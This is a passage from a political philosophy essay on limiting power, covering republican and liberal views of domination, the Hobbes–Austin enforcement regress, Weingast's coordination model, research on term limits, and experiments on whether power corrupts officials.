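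Niko Kolodny doubts that the republican complaint is about power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that we object to being somebody's inferior, and that Pettit's theory mistakes this for an objection to being exposed to interference. He adds that everyone is always exposed to what a large enough group of other people might do, and no constitution can change that. A vote doesn't give a person control over the state either, because one vote among millions almost never decides anything. If the baker has no control over the official on his own, it is hard to see how he gains it by joining a million other people who have none either.

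Pettit had argued in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that nobody can reasonably ask for more than an equal share in controlling the state, because if each citizen could personally stop it, each could also stop it from protecting the others. He offers a test of whether people have that share. When the state builds a prison next to someone's house, she should be able to regard it as bad luck rather than the act of a hostile will that singled out people like her. Kolodny can reply that, as he claimed, equality now matters more than control in Pettit's account.

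This objection works better against voting than against Pettit's rights of contestation. If a court can order the official to justify the baker's detention or release him, the baker has a way to stop the detention even when nobody else in the town supports him. Montesquieu favored this kind of power of refusal. But the court gives the baker no comparable power over a tax or a war, and in those cases Kolodny's account of what equality requires seems more convincing than the claim that each citizen is in control.

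### Employers and firms

Limits on the state can still leave people under private power, as employers showed long before anyone worried about companies that build AI systems. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, owned the town near Chicago where many of his workers lived. During the depression that began in 1893, he cut their wages but not their rents. An employee who displeased the company could lose both his job and his home, though the company could not jail him. When the workers went on strike in 1894, the federal government obtained a court order against the strike's leaders and sent soldiers to Chicago.

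Constant's list of rights restrains public authorities and protects property, so it would have protected Pullman's ownership of the houses. A family with no savings has difficulty leaving during a depression, though a reader of Constant might say that the workers had freely signed their contracts and could go. The state needs new powers to help such families.

The liberal answer is to rely mainly on competition. Hayek thought that a millionaire has much less power over his employees than the lowest official who can use the state's force, because employees can look for better terms elsewhere. When property has many owners, none of them controls a person's whole life. He even argued that a member of a racial minority who owns nothing is freer if others in that minority own property and can employ him than if the state owns everything.

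As with the vault, this protection depends on employers having different dispositions. Hayek warned that the benefits of division disappear if firms "combine to concerted action", but employers who share a prejudice may all reject the same applicant without coordinating. For much of the twentieth century, many firms in the United States kept Black workers out of their better jobs. In 1964 Congress banned this practice and set up a federal commission to handle complaints. The law increased workers' freedom and also gave the state more power over firms.

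Monopoly removes the worker's or customer's chance to go elsewhere, and Hayek distrusted monopolists. He blamed both organised capital and organised labour for the growth of monopoly in Britain. Where monopoly was unavoidable, he usually preferred a private company under strong state control to state ownership, with price controls strict enough to leave no extraordinary profits. He accepted that this might make services worse. But he argued that a government that runs the railways has to defend them against criticism, because admitting an abuse means admitting its own fault. He also wanted to keep the railways, the airlines and the gas supply as separate monopolies, since customers are weaker when one authority controls all three.

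Hayek therefore allowed the state considerable power over some firms, and his dispute with republicans is mainly about how to curb private power. Pettit wants a state strong enough to prevent private domination (*dominium*) without dominating people itself (*imperium*). He supports trade unions, protection against unfair dismissal, and an income that lets people leave a bad job. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compares the American workplace to a small dictatorship because many employers can dismiss people even for what they say outside working hours. She thinks workers need a voice in how firms are run as well as a right to leave. Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), takes a republican view of domination but shares much of Hayek's confidence in competition, and he would spend public money to make it easier for workers to move.

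The republican answer depends on citizens controlling the state that protects them, and Kolodny's and Simpson's objections show how hard this is. An inspector with the power to close a mill can protect its workers, but he can also take a bribe from the owner or threaten to put everyone out of work. If the state takes over the mill, the workers' employer also commands the police. Giving workers the right to sue over unfair dismissal enlarges the state much less, because a judge only has to settle the dispute, not run the mill.

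The Pullman Company similarly lost the houses it rented to its workers. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the company's charter did not entitle it to own a town, and ordered it to sell the property it did not need for its business. The ruling reduced the company's power over its workers without making the state their landlord.

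## Whether a limit can hold without a stronger power to enforce it

The Pullman Company obeyed the order to sell its houses because the state of Illinois was stronger than the company and could have forced it to. No stronger power can force a state to obey in the same way. If a constitution forbids the government to jail anyone without trial and the government does it anyway, the police, the prisons and the army all take their orders from the government that broke the law. Hobbes used this to object to every plan for limiting power. His objection, the enforcement regress, is that whoever enforces the limit needs a greater power, which then needs a limit too.

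### Hobbes and Austin on the highest power

Hobbes states the objection near the end of chapter 20 of *Leviathan*. He writes that anyone who thinks the sovereign's power too great and wants to reduce it "must subject himself to the power that can limit it", which has to be a greater one. In a later chapter he adds that people who place the laws above the sovereign also place a judge above him. That judge is a second power, which requires a third to punish it, and so on without end.

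Suppose the townspeople forbid their official to jail anyone without trial and hire a sheriff to make him obey. The sheriff needs more men than the official has, so he too can jail people without trial. A governor strong enough to restrain the sheriff could do the same. Hobbes thinks this series of enforcers has to end with someone whom nobody limits, and that people should accept this from the start.

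The English jurist John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), makes a similar argument about what the word "law" means. For Austin, a law is a command that a sovereign gives to his subjects and backs with punishment. A sovereign bound by law would have to be subject to another sovereign, so Austin calls supreme power limited by law "a flat contradiction in terms". If every sovereign had another above him, the series would be infinite, which Austin thinks absurd.

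Austin applies this to promises that sovereigns make about their own conduct. The Roman people once resolved never to pass a law imposing a penalty on a particular person, and wrote this into their code of laws. Austin admires the principle, but he says the people could still have passed such a law, and their courts would have had to treat it as valid. England and Scotland united on terms that barred Parliament from ever abolishing either country's established church. Austin says that abolishing one might be immoral and even sinful, but it would not be illegal.

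The United States looks like a counterexample to Austin's theory, because American courts may refuse to apply a law that goes beyond the powers of Congress. Austin replies that the sovereign is the citizens of all the states taken together, not Congress, since three quarters of the states can amend the constitution. This reply saves his theory, but with it he concedes much of what Constant wanted, because every body that governs Americans from day to day has legal limits and the only body without them hardly ever acts.

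Austin also allows for limits that are not laws. He calls a sovereign's act "unconstitutional" if it breaks a maxim that the sovereign usually follows and that most people, or most influential people, approve of. A sovereign who does this risks censure and perhaps resistance. So Austin has shown only that a sovereign's own courts cannot punish him while he remains sovereign, not whether anything else can stop him.

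The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal limit can be part of the rule by which judges and officials recognise something as law, rather than a command to the sovereign. If that rule excludes any statute that jails a person by name, such a statute is void, just as an unwitnessed will is. But the limit holds only if judges and jailers accept the rule and act on it.

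A ruler has very little force of his own, so restraining him does not require a single stronger party, as the regress assumes it does. In an essay of 1741, the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have nothing to support them but opinion. Even a sultan who drives his subjects like animals has to persuade his guards. If enough people stop obeying, they can restrain a ruler without building a bigger army than his. This is difficult to start because each person would prefer that others disobey first.

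### Opinion and parchment

In 1815 Constant objects to his own view by asking how anyone can "confine the power other than with power". His first answer is public opinion. He argues that once somebody has clearly proved that no authority is unlimited, this becomes the general opinion and nobody dares to claim unlimited power. That opinion also deprives a despot of the excuse that the people authorised his crimes.

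Opinion can stop rulers from claiming a power, such as the right to kill people without trial, but it may not stop them from using it. In June 1794 the French Convention did not claim that right and kept its Revolutionary Tribunal, but it denied the accused a defence lawyer and left the judges only two verdicts, acquittal or death.

Constant's second safeguard was to give officials an interest in staying within their powers, as Madison had also proposed. Madison distrusted written limits because state legislatures had broken them, and *The Federalist 48* supports his remark about "parchment barriers" with two examples. Virginia's constitution declared the branches of government separate, yet Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts, and remarked that 173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one. In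 Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether anyone had broken the state's constitution, and found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and interfered with judges' salaries. Madison conceded in *The Federalist 50* that many of the censors had been leaders of the parties whose conduct they were judging. He also thought their findings had not changed the legislature's behaviour.

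Madison still found some use for a bill of rights. In a letter to Jefferson in October 1788, he wrote that overbearing majorities had violated bills of rights in every state. But he thought that their solemn declarations might gradually become part of national sentiment, much as Constant hoped. He added that if a government usurped power, a bill of rights would give people good ground for an appeal to the community. Used this way, a written limit is meant to help subjects agree on when to resist their ruler, so it does not have to restrain him by itself.

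### Citizens as the enforcers

The political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models how citizens might enforce limits together. It treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem, in which each group needs to know what the others will do before it can act sensibly. A ruler can survive the anger of some subjects but not of all, so he does best to target one group at a time. The example below has the same structure, with illustrative numbers.

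A ruler takes 3 units from the bakers of a town and leaves the weavers alone. Each group loses 1 unit if it resists. If both resist, the ruler gets nothing, but if only one does, he still takes the 3 units from the bakers.

| What the groups do | Result for the bakers | Result for the weavers |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | −1 | −1 |
| Only the bakers resist | −4 | 0 |
| Only the weavers resist | −3 | −1 |
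| Neither resists | −3 | 0 |

The weavers are better off doing nothing, whatever the bakers do. The bakers know this, so they don't resist either. The bakers lose 3, although the two groups could have stopped the ruler by giving up a total of 2.

The weavers have more to think about if the ruler will still be there next year. Suppose that if they fail to help now, neither group will ever help the other again. The ruler then robs one group in every later period, choosing it at random. The weavers can expect to lose half of 3, or 1.5, each time. If d is their discount factor, as in the model of elections, these losses are worth 1.5d + 1.5d² and so on, which adds up to 1.5d/(1 − d). Helping costs them 1 now. If it protects them from then on, they should help when

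1.5d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 0.4.

A ruler who expects the bakers and weavers to resist together has no reason to rob either group, so neither has to resist. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing because respecting it is in the ruler's own interest. Hobbes was right that whatever limits the ruler must be stronger than he is, and the bakers and weavers together are stronger. But nobody has to force the weavers to help. They help because they may be robbed next, so the limit doesn't need a still stronger power to enforce it.

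The argument is weaker if the weavers have less reason to fear being robbed later. If p is the chance that they are the ones robbed in any later period, their expected loss per period is 3p, and they help if d is at least 1/(1 + 3p).

| Chance that the weavers are the next victims (p) | Lowest discount factor at which they help |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 |
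| 0 | They never help |

A ruler who always robs the same small minority can ignore this kind of limit, unless other people resist on principle. In 1942, for example, most Americans had little reason to think that the army would remove them after it had removed their Japanese neighbours. A ruler can also buy off the bystanders. If he offers the weavers 1 of the 3 he takes from the bakers, they lose 2 instead of 1 by helping the bakers. Helping is then worthwhile only if the weavers' discount factor is at least 0.57, even when they are as likely as the bakers to be robbed later.

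The model shows that a limit can hold but not that it will. If each group expects the other to do nothing, each is right to do nothing, and the town may stay like that for generations, even if its people are as brave and sensible as those of a neighbouring town whose ruler keeps to the law.

### Why the limit has to be clear

In the example, both groups know at once that the ruler has broken the rules. If he instead calls the money a lawful tax, the bakers may believe him, and the weavers can no longer be sure that the bakers will resist. With a discount factor of 0.5, the weavers would gain protection worth 1.5 if both groups resisted, but they would lose 1 by resisting whether or not the bakers joined them. They should therefore resist only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the bakers will too. The bakers must make a similar guess about the weavers, so both groups may privately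 think the tax illegal and still do nothing.

A limit is easier to enforce if a plain fact shows whether the ruler has broken it. If a law bans "unjust" imprisonment, people have to judge each case. If it says that nobody may spend a third night in jail without seeing a judge, anyone can count the nights. Bentham saw this advantage in express agreements. Constant's rule that the sovereign may pass only necessary and just laws is hard to check in this way, but his demand for due process is much easier.

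A court can help a limit hold even if it has no soldiers. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people need a common institution to classify acts as lawful or unlawful, and can then do much of the punishing themselves. They criticise social scientists who equate law with a government able to enforce its rules. If a judge rules the baker's detention illegal, both the bakers and the weavers learn that the ruler has broken the law, and each group knows the other has heard the ruling. The ruling is much less useful if the two groups trust different judges.

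Hobbes could still reply that it is dangerous to let subjects decide when their ruler has gone too far. In 1642 Charles I and Parliament both claimed to be defending the law, and Englishmen went to war on both sides. If people read a limit differently, some will resist while others help the government suppress them. The coordination account meets this objection only where most people would recognise the same act as a breach.

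Weingast's main historical case is the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Tories had supported the Crown while it pursued their Whig rivals. When James II threatened the Tories' own offices and church, they joined the Whigs to replace him. In 1689 the two parties drew up a declaration that barred a king from, among other things, suspending laws or raising money without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories could both see whether a later king had done either, even though they disagreed about nearly everything else.

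The effect of resistance also depends on who joins it. In Desierto and Koyama's *The political power of civil society*, a political actor can weaken a ruler directly by joining the opposition, whereas ordinary citizens can only make it harder for him to govern. If governing becomes hard enough, political actors start to defect. Groups with both kinds of members are therefore the most effective in their model. For example, an association of bakers would be more effective if it included a few members of parliament and an army officer.

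### Why a ruler might want to be bound

Rulers have reasons besides fear of resistance to respect limits. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why powerful people would obey a constitution that nobody above them can enforce. He accepts that coordination is part of the answer, and adds that politicians who expect to lose office may protect rules that will then shelter them. People also build careers, organisations and plans around existing institutions, which makes those institutions increasingly hard to abandon.

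President Franklin Roosevelt met resistance in 1937 when he asked Congress to let him add up to six judges to a Supreme Court that had struck down several of his laws. The Constitution did not fix the number of judges at nine, and his party held about three quarters of the Senate, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. The case is only partial evidence that a limit can hold without a stronger power to enforce it, because the Court had begun to uphold his laws that spring and his supporters had less need of new judges.

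Some rulers gain support by making themselves easier to remove. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power. He promises to reward them after he wins, but at that point he would rather keep the money. If nobody could remove him, nobody would believe the promise, and few would fight for him. He recruits more people by creating a court of supporters who can bring him down if he cheats any of them. Such a court protects only its own members, so the leader could keep every promise to them and still rob everyone else.

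Lenders have the same worry as the captains. In 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of many of the Crown's debts, and his creditors could not make him pay. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that people invest less if a sovereign seems likely to change property rights for his own benefit, so a government that wants economic growth has to credibly commit to respecting them. They point out that English government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders trusted a king bound by Parliament more than they had trusted his predecessors. But England was also fighting an expensive war, and Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that the interest rates it paid remained high and volatile for decades after the revolution of 1688.

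A threat to remove a ruler can also make him behave worse, because it gives him less reason to care about the future. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) argues that autocrats have a reason to keep a country productive if they expect to go on taxing it. This is another reason to make limits clear. A ruler who knows which acts would unite his subjects against him can avoid those acts and feel safe. If they may overthrow him whatever he does, he has less reason to restrain himself.

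### Evidence from constitutional rights and term limits

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined whether governments treat people better after a constitution grants any of six political rights. They compared the constitutions of most of the world's countries over about sixty years with measures of how governments behaved. Rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech, were not associated with better treatment, but the rights to form trade unions and political parties were. Chilton and Versteeg think this is because a union or party has both a reason to defend its right and the means to do it.

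Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) adds survey experiments and case studies. It reports a similar benefit for freedom of religion, which churches can defend, but none for bans on torture. They conclude that even organised groups can usually only slow down a government determined to repress them.

We would expect these results if citizens enforce limits by coordinating. A union's members already know one another, and its leaders can tell them when to act. The protection the baker needs most, against being jailed, lacks this advantage because a prisoner is alone in his cell. He may be safer if he belongs to a bakers' union that will strike when the official jails him.

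The comparison cannot prove that writing down a right caused the better treatment. A country may guarantee the right to form unions because its unions are already strong, and that strength, rather than the guarantee, may protect them. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to address this problem, but no method can adjust for a difference that nobody has measured. Weingast's model, for example, depends on what each group expects the others to do, which nobody can observe directly. Figures on abuse also depend on who reports it. If a new right encourages victims to speak out, reported abuse can rise even while the government's conduct improves.

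Presidential term limits are a sharper test because they are easy to understand. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley, Meng and colleagues, 2020) surveyed presidents in about a hundred countries since 2000. Of those who reached the end of their last permitted term, about a third tried to stay. None ignored the constitution outright. Most tried to amend it, while others adopted a new one, asked a court to reinterpret it, postponed an election or put a loyal substitute in office. About a third of the attempts failed, usually because politicians and the public resisted; courts seldom stopped a president.

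Presidents often evade term limits through constitutional amendments or court rulings, which suggests that they take the danger of a clear breach seriously. Not everyone sees a third term after a lawful amendment as the same offence. In Bolivia, voters refused in 2016 to let President Evo Morales stand again, but the next year the country's constitutional court held that the limit violated his human rights. But when President Blaise Compaoré tried to have Burkina Faso's parliament change the limit in 2014, crowds set fire to the parliament building, and he resigned the next day.

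The survey cannot show how many presidents left *because* of the limit. Some who left on time may have been tired, or too unpopular to win again. Others may have wanted to stay but seen that an attempt would fail, in which case the limit worked but the survey had no attempt to record.

A clear limit is also weak if the president's allies can easily rewrite it. North and Weingast note that the same rules have very different effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise them. El Salvador's constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row, but in 2021 judges appointed by President Nayib Bukele's allies in the legislature ruled that he could run again. Any amendment still needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election between them. In January 2025 Bukele's allies removed that requirement, and on 31 July they used the new procedure to abolish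 presidential term limits in a single day. Bukele had won the 2024 election with about 85 per cent of the vote, so most of the people who could have resisted the change had recently voted for him.

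## Whether power corrupts its holders or attracts the corrupt

Bukele's supporters had seen how he governed and trusted him with more time in office. Their trust made sense only if more power would not change how he behaved. Officials who abuse great power may have been decent until they held it, may have wanted the office because it would let them do harm, or may be ordinary people who do whatever the job rewards.

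Each explanation favours a different remedy. If power changes people, a gentle official may become cruel after a few years in the post, so a town has more reason to limit what any official may do. If cruel people seek the post, the town can try to recognise them and turn them away. If officials respond to rewards and penalties, the town can restrain even a selfish one by threatening to dismiss him, as in the model of electoral control. All three may be true of the same official, so the choice of remedy depends on how much each contributes.

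### Acton, Creighton and Hayek

The best-known claim that power changes people is Lord Acton's "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote this to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, in a letter of 5 April 1887, printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. He thought Creighton's history of the papacy was far too gentle with popes who had set up the Inquisition. Acton argued that historians should presume that popes and kings had done wrong, and presume it more strongly the more power they had held, because nobody had been able to bring them to justice in their lifetimes.

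His next sentence makes a different claim, that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have only influence and no authority, and that authority makes them worse. Acton therefore thought that many powerful people were bad for some reason other than their power, though he didn't say what. His evidence was a list of rulers and religious leaders, from Luther and Calvin to Elizabeth I and Louis XIV. The list cannot show how much of their wickedness predated their power, because it includes nobody with the same character but no power.

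Creighton agreed in his reply that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than other people's. But he pitied them as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". The historian Herbert Butterfield later remarked in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that Acton's maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If power would have corrupted anyone, the man who held it seems less to blame. The same assumption would also be the best possible argument for limiting power, since no method of choosing rulers could find a safe one.

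Hayek opened *Why the Worst Get on Top*, the tenth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, with Acton's maxim in the stronger form "All power corrupts", but the chapter is mostly about selection. Hayek argues that totalitarian government tends towards cruelty even if its founders are not thugs. In his account, a dictator who wants to impose a single plan on a whole country must soon either abandon ordinary morals or fail. He needs people who will spy, lie and punish the innocent on his orders. Decent people refuse such work or do it badly, so those willing to do it win promotion. A leader can also build a large, united following most easily from people who believe what they hear and hate a common enemy.

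Hayek argues that the extent of a power affects who ends up holding it. A town that lets its constables jail anyone they like will attract applicants who want to jail people and lose the constables who can't bear to do it. Concern about bad holders therefore supports Constant's remedy of limiting the extent of power, because the town could attract better applicants by narrowing the constables' powers. Hayek goes too far, though, if he means that wide powers always bring the worst people to the top. From 1940 the British government could direct workers and take control of property, yet its ministers left office peacefully after the voters rejected Churchill in 1945. Hayek could reply that everyone expected those powers to end with the war.

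### Experiments that give people power

An experimenter can separate the effect of power from the character of those who seek it by assigning power at random. The psychologist David Kipnis did so in *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), in which students managed workers they could not see. Some managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them, while others could only persuade. Kipnis kept the workers' output the same for every manager. Managers with the formal powers gave more orders, thought less of the work, took more of the credit for it and wanted less contact with the workers. They became more contemptuous, but the experiment did not test whether they would also steal, because they had no opportunity to do so.

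Many later psychologists gave their volunteers no power and only asked them to remember having some. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues did this and then asked the volunteers to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that they were ignoring other people's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment at about twenty universities and did not find the effect.

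In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) raised other doubts about such studies. Volunteers may guess what the experimenter expects, and remembering power may not be much like having it. The researchers therefore let students at a Swiss business school decide how much real money other people in the room would get.

In their first experiment, they recruited 478 students and randomly made 162 of them leaders. A leader with one follower began with 220 points, worth real money, and the follower had 190. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 points while the follower lost 180. Other leaders had three followers, who shared the losses. Each leader decided once, anonymously, and the followers had no say.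 The table gives the estimated share of leaders who took points for themselves when their followers lost more than they gained.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These figures allow a rough comparison between choosing better leaders and giving them less power. Assume that anyone who takes the money with the least power would also take it with the most. Then 39% of the students would take it in either position, 22% would refuse in both, and the other 39% would take it only with the most power. A town that promoted only people who had behaved well in the small post would exclude the first group, but it could not tell the other two apart. Of those it promoted, 39 out of every 61, or 64%, would take the money. If it promoted people at random, 78% would take it, and if it kept everyone in the small post, 39% would.

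Screening helps in this example, but less than reducing the power does. The game overstates the benefit of limits because its fourth option is useful only for taking money, while a real official also needs his powers for honest work.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions. They first asked all the students what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% chose the option that enriched the leader at the follower's expense, and every leader learned this result. They then gave 72 leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and a more lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option at the start, 81% of those who gained power chose that option at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53% of those who did not gain power.

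The students had also completed a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored higher for honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. But gaining power increased selfish choices about as much among honest leaders as among dishonest ones, as far as the experimenters could tell. The increase was greater among leaders with high testosterone. So it is still worth choosing an honest official, but his honesty when appointed doesn't guarantee that he will resist the temptations of a more powerful post.

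It is less clear that power corrupted these students in the sense of changing their characters. A leader with a fourth option could gain 150 points instead of 50, and a person may turn down a small bribe but accept a large one without having become any worse. Extra followers also spread the harm from the same gain. In the second experiment, when a leader gained 50 points, a single follower lost 60 of his 70, whereas three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to a politician whose theft costs each taxpayer very little. A better test of character would be to take the power away again and see whether the leaders still behaved selfishly.

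Some evidence suggests that power can also alter how people see themselves. Mead and colleagues (2018) told 206 people that they had achieved the best score for leadership, but told only half of them that they would be the boss in a group task and control the rewards (University of Melbourne, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*). Among people with high testosterone, those who expected to be the boss scored higher on a measure of entitlement and willingness to exploit others. Nobody had yet offered them more money for behaving badly, so a larger temptation does not explain the difference. But a brief feeling of entitlement in a laboratory may have little to do with how a person behaves after years in office.

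### Who wants to work for the government

An experiment that appoints leaders at random cannot show who would have applied. To find out, Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied students in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the numbers, earning more money for higher ones. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but in the 2014 draft, 34% of the 669 students reported a total so high that only 1% of honest players would reach it.

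Students who reported higher totals were modestly more likely to want a government job, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in the total. Hanna and Wang also gave the dice task to 165 government nurses whose attendance had already been checked in random inspections. Nurses with totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent, so behavior in the task was related to conduct at work.

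The pattern was the opposite in Denmark. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) asked law, economics and political science students in Copenhagen to guess dice rolls and report each guess after seeing the roll. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

A simple model in Hanna and Wang suggests why the countries might differ. Somebody applies for a government job if

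k + g(P, C) > f(A).

Here k is the government salary, and f(A) is what a person of ability A could earn in a private job. The term g(P, C) is what else the person gets from the government job, and it increases with their wish to serve the public (P) and their willingness to cheat (C). If officials can easily collect bribes, g is large for a dishonest applicant. If they can't, a dishonest applicant who cares mainly about money will compare the salaries and probably choose the private job. Danish government jobs offer little chance of bribes and pay less than private ones, and Barfort and colleagues found that students who cheated more also cared more about pay.

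If this explanation is right, reducing what officials can take, or catching those who take it, would serve the aims of both old camps, because it would restrain current officials and also discourage dishonest people from applying. But the explanation does not fit Russia well. Corruption is common in the Russian public sector, yet dishonest students in Moscow tended to prefer private employers, especially in finance. The explanation could still hold if dishonesty pays even better in Russian finance than in government, but then a country's level of official corruption is not enough to predict who will apply for government jobs.

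Barfort and colleagues also asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, and higher government pay attracted more of the dishonest students. This complicates the model of electoral control, in which voters keep a ruler honest by making his office worth keeping. A high salary may improve the conduct of whoever holds the office while also attracting people who care more about money.

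Later research makes selection look less important. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, by Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, found that across ten countries, students who wanted public jobs cheated more where corruption was worse. That could happen without any selection, since students in more corrupt countries may cheat more whatever career they want. *Public sector honesty and corruption* used a field experiment in 40 countries to test whether employees tried to return a lost wallet. Public and private employees did not differ overall, although they did within particular countries, and the results did not support the selection explanation. *Does corruption perception increase public servant corruptibility* (2025) reviews the research and describes the evidence on who enters public service as mixed.

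If the differences between countries don't come from who applies, they might come from office culture. *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* reports randomised trials in five countries in which reminding public employees of their professional identity did not make them more honest. But a brief reminder may be a weak substitute for years in an office, just as remembering having power is a weak substitute for holding it.

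Even where dishonest people seek office, an employer may struggle to identify them. Hanna and Wang asked the nurses whether they agreed with statements about bribery and promotion, and the nurses' answers predicted neither their dice totals nor their absences. The dice task predicted absences better, but nobody's job depended on the result. If the town used the task to choose its official, even a dishonest applicant would have a good reason to report his rolls truthfully.

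### From students to heads of state

In the second Swiss experiment, leaders could gain at most an extra three dollars a round. They were about 21 years old, they decided in secret, and nobody could punish or replace them. A president can gain far more from abusing his power, but he can also lose his office, his reputation or his life. We therefore cannot infer from the experiments what proportion of presidents would steal. They do show that many people who behave decently with a little power behave worse when they have more of it and answer to no one, as is the case for a ruler whom nobody can remove.

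*Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), by Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig, compares Indian candidates who won seats with those who came second. Both groups had sought office, so differences between them are hard to explain by who chose to run. The winners' wealth grew about 3 to 5 per cent a year faster, and most of the gain went to those who became ministers. This suggests that the amount of power matters, although ministers are not chosen at random.

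In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found evidence that accountability matters too. They used government audits of Brazilian towns, whose mayors could serve no more than two terms in a row. Mayors who could still stand for re-election misused 27% less money than mayors in their last term. Second-term mayors had also had the incentive of re-election in their first term, so losing it seems to have changed how some of them behaved. The result also means that selection alone had not produced honest mayors, even though voters had already watched them govern for four years.

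The character of heads of state matters most where little restrains them. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because such deaths change the ruler at a roughly random time. Economic growth often changed afterwards, for better or worse, and the effect was strongest in autocracies. Those who rely on good rulers can cite this as evidence that choosing well matters a great deal, but autocracies are also where it is hardest to choose well or to correct a bad choice.

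Most of these studies measure whether people take money for themselves, but rulers have done some of their worst harm for other reasons. Creighton thought that people feel less guilt when they do wrong for an institution or an idea than when they do it for their own benefit. He blamed the Inquisition on the medieval church's clear ideal of what society should be, and he considered such an ideal dangerous to those who have one. Robespierre, the most famous member of the Committee of Public Safety, lived in rented rooms and took no bribes. His admirers called him the Incorruptible, and he would probably have behaved honestly in such studies.

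## What limits cost when a government needs power

The French Convention set up the Committee of Public Safety in April 1793 because France was at war with most of its neighbours and facing a revolt in the west. By the summer of 1794, courts acting under the committee's rule had sent thousands of people to the guillotine. The committee had also supplied the armies that drove the invaders out. A weaker committee might have killed fewer people but lost the war, so anyone who wants to limit a government's power has to consider what will happen when the country needs that power.

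### Dangers without a known bound

Under Hamilton's rule that a government's powers should match its purposes, how much power it needs depends on how large its future dangers might be. In *The Federalist 23* (1787), he says defence requires the powers to raise armies, build fleets, and direct and pay for both. These powers "ought to exist without limitation", he writes, because the dangers to a nation are infinite. He argues that people who don't trust the proposed government with such powers should reject it altogether, and that if the country is too large for any government to hold them safely, it should split into several smaller unions.

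Hamilton's evidence was the existing Congress. The states were legally bound to supply as many men and as much money as it demanded, but they often didn't. Congress had almost unlimited scope in this area but very little capability, so Hamilton wanted to let the federal government tax and recruit people directly. Congress's failure shows that a government can be too weak even when the law sets few limits on what it can demand, but it doesn't show that the new government's powers had to be unlimited.

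In *The Federalist 34* (1788), Hamilton estimates that Britain spent at most a fifteenth of its public income on civil government and the rest on its forces and on debts from past wars. He puts the ordinary needs of the American state governments at about £200,000 a year, but says that nobody can set a limit to the needs of the Union. Even a peaceful nation may have to fight, because its neighbours may choose war. He challenges anyone who thinks they can calculate a safe ceiling to produce their data, and predicts that it will be as vague as an estimate of how long the world will last.

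If nobody can estimate the largest danger, any fixed ceiling on military power may turn out to be too low. But nobody can estimate how badly future officials will behave either, and Hamilton dismisses that fear as guesswork while treating the fear of invasion as decisive. His argument also doesn't apply to a limit in the constitution he was defending, which bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. This limit allows the army to be as large as a war requires, but the executive has to keep asking Congress for money.

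Some of Hamilton's opponents wanted to let the federal government tax only imports. In *The Federalist 35* (1788), he replies that a government confined to a few taxes will raise them too high. Heavy import duties would encourage smuggling, give manufacturers a premature monopoly, and reduce the capital of merchants who couldn't pass the duty on to their customers. They would also fall hardest on states like New York, which imported a lot and manufactured little. Hamilton had earlier pointed out that a government has a reason to keep duties moderate, because revenue falls if people stop buying. He adds here that this holds only while the government has other taxes to turn to. A government desperate for money will try a higher duty with harsher penalties, and may take a long time to learn that the increase has failed.

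### Precautions that create other risks

The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule turned Hamilton's argument into a general theory in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). He compares rules against the abuse of power to safety rules for drugs and nuclear plants. A regulator who bans every drug that might do harm will also keep useful drugs from the sick, and a constitution that guards against every abuse may leave people exposed to other dangers.

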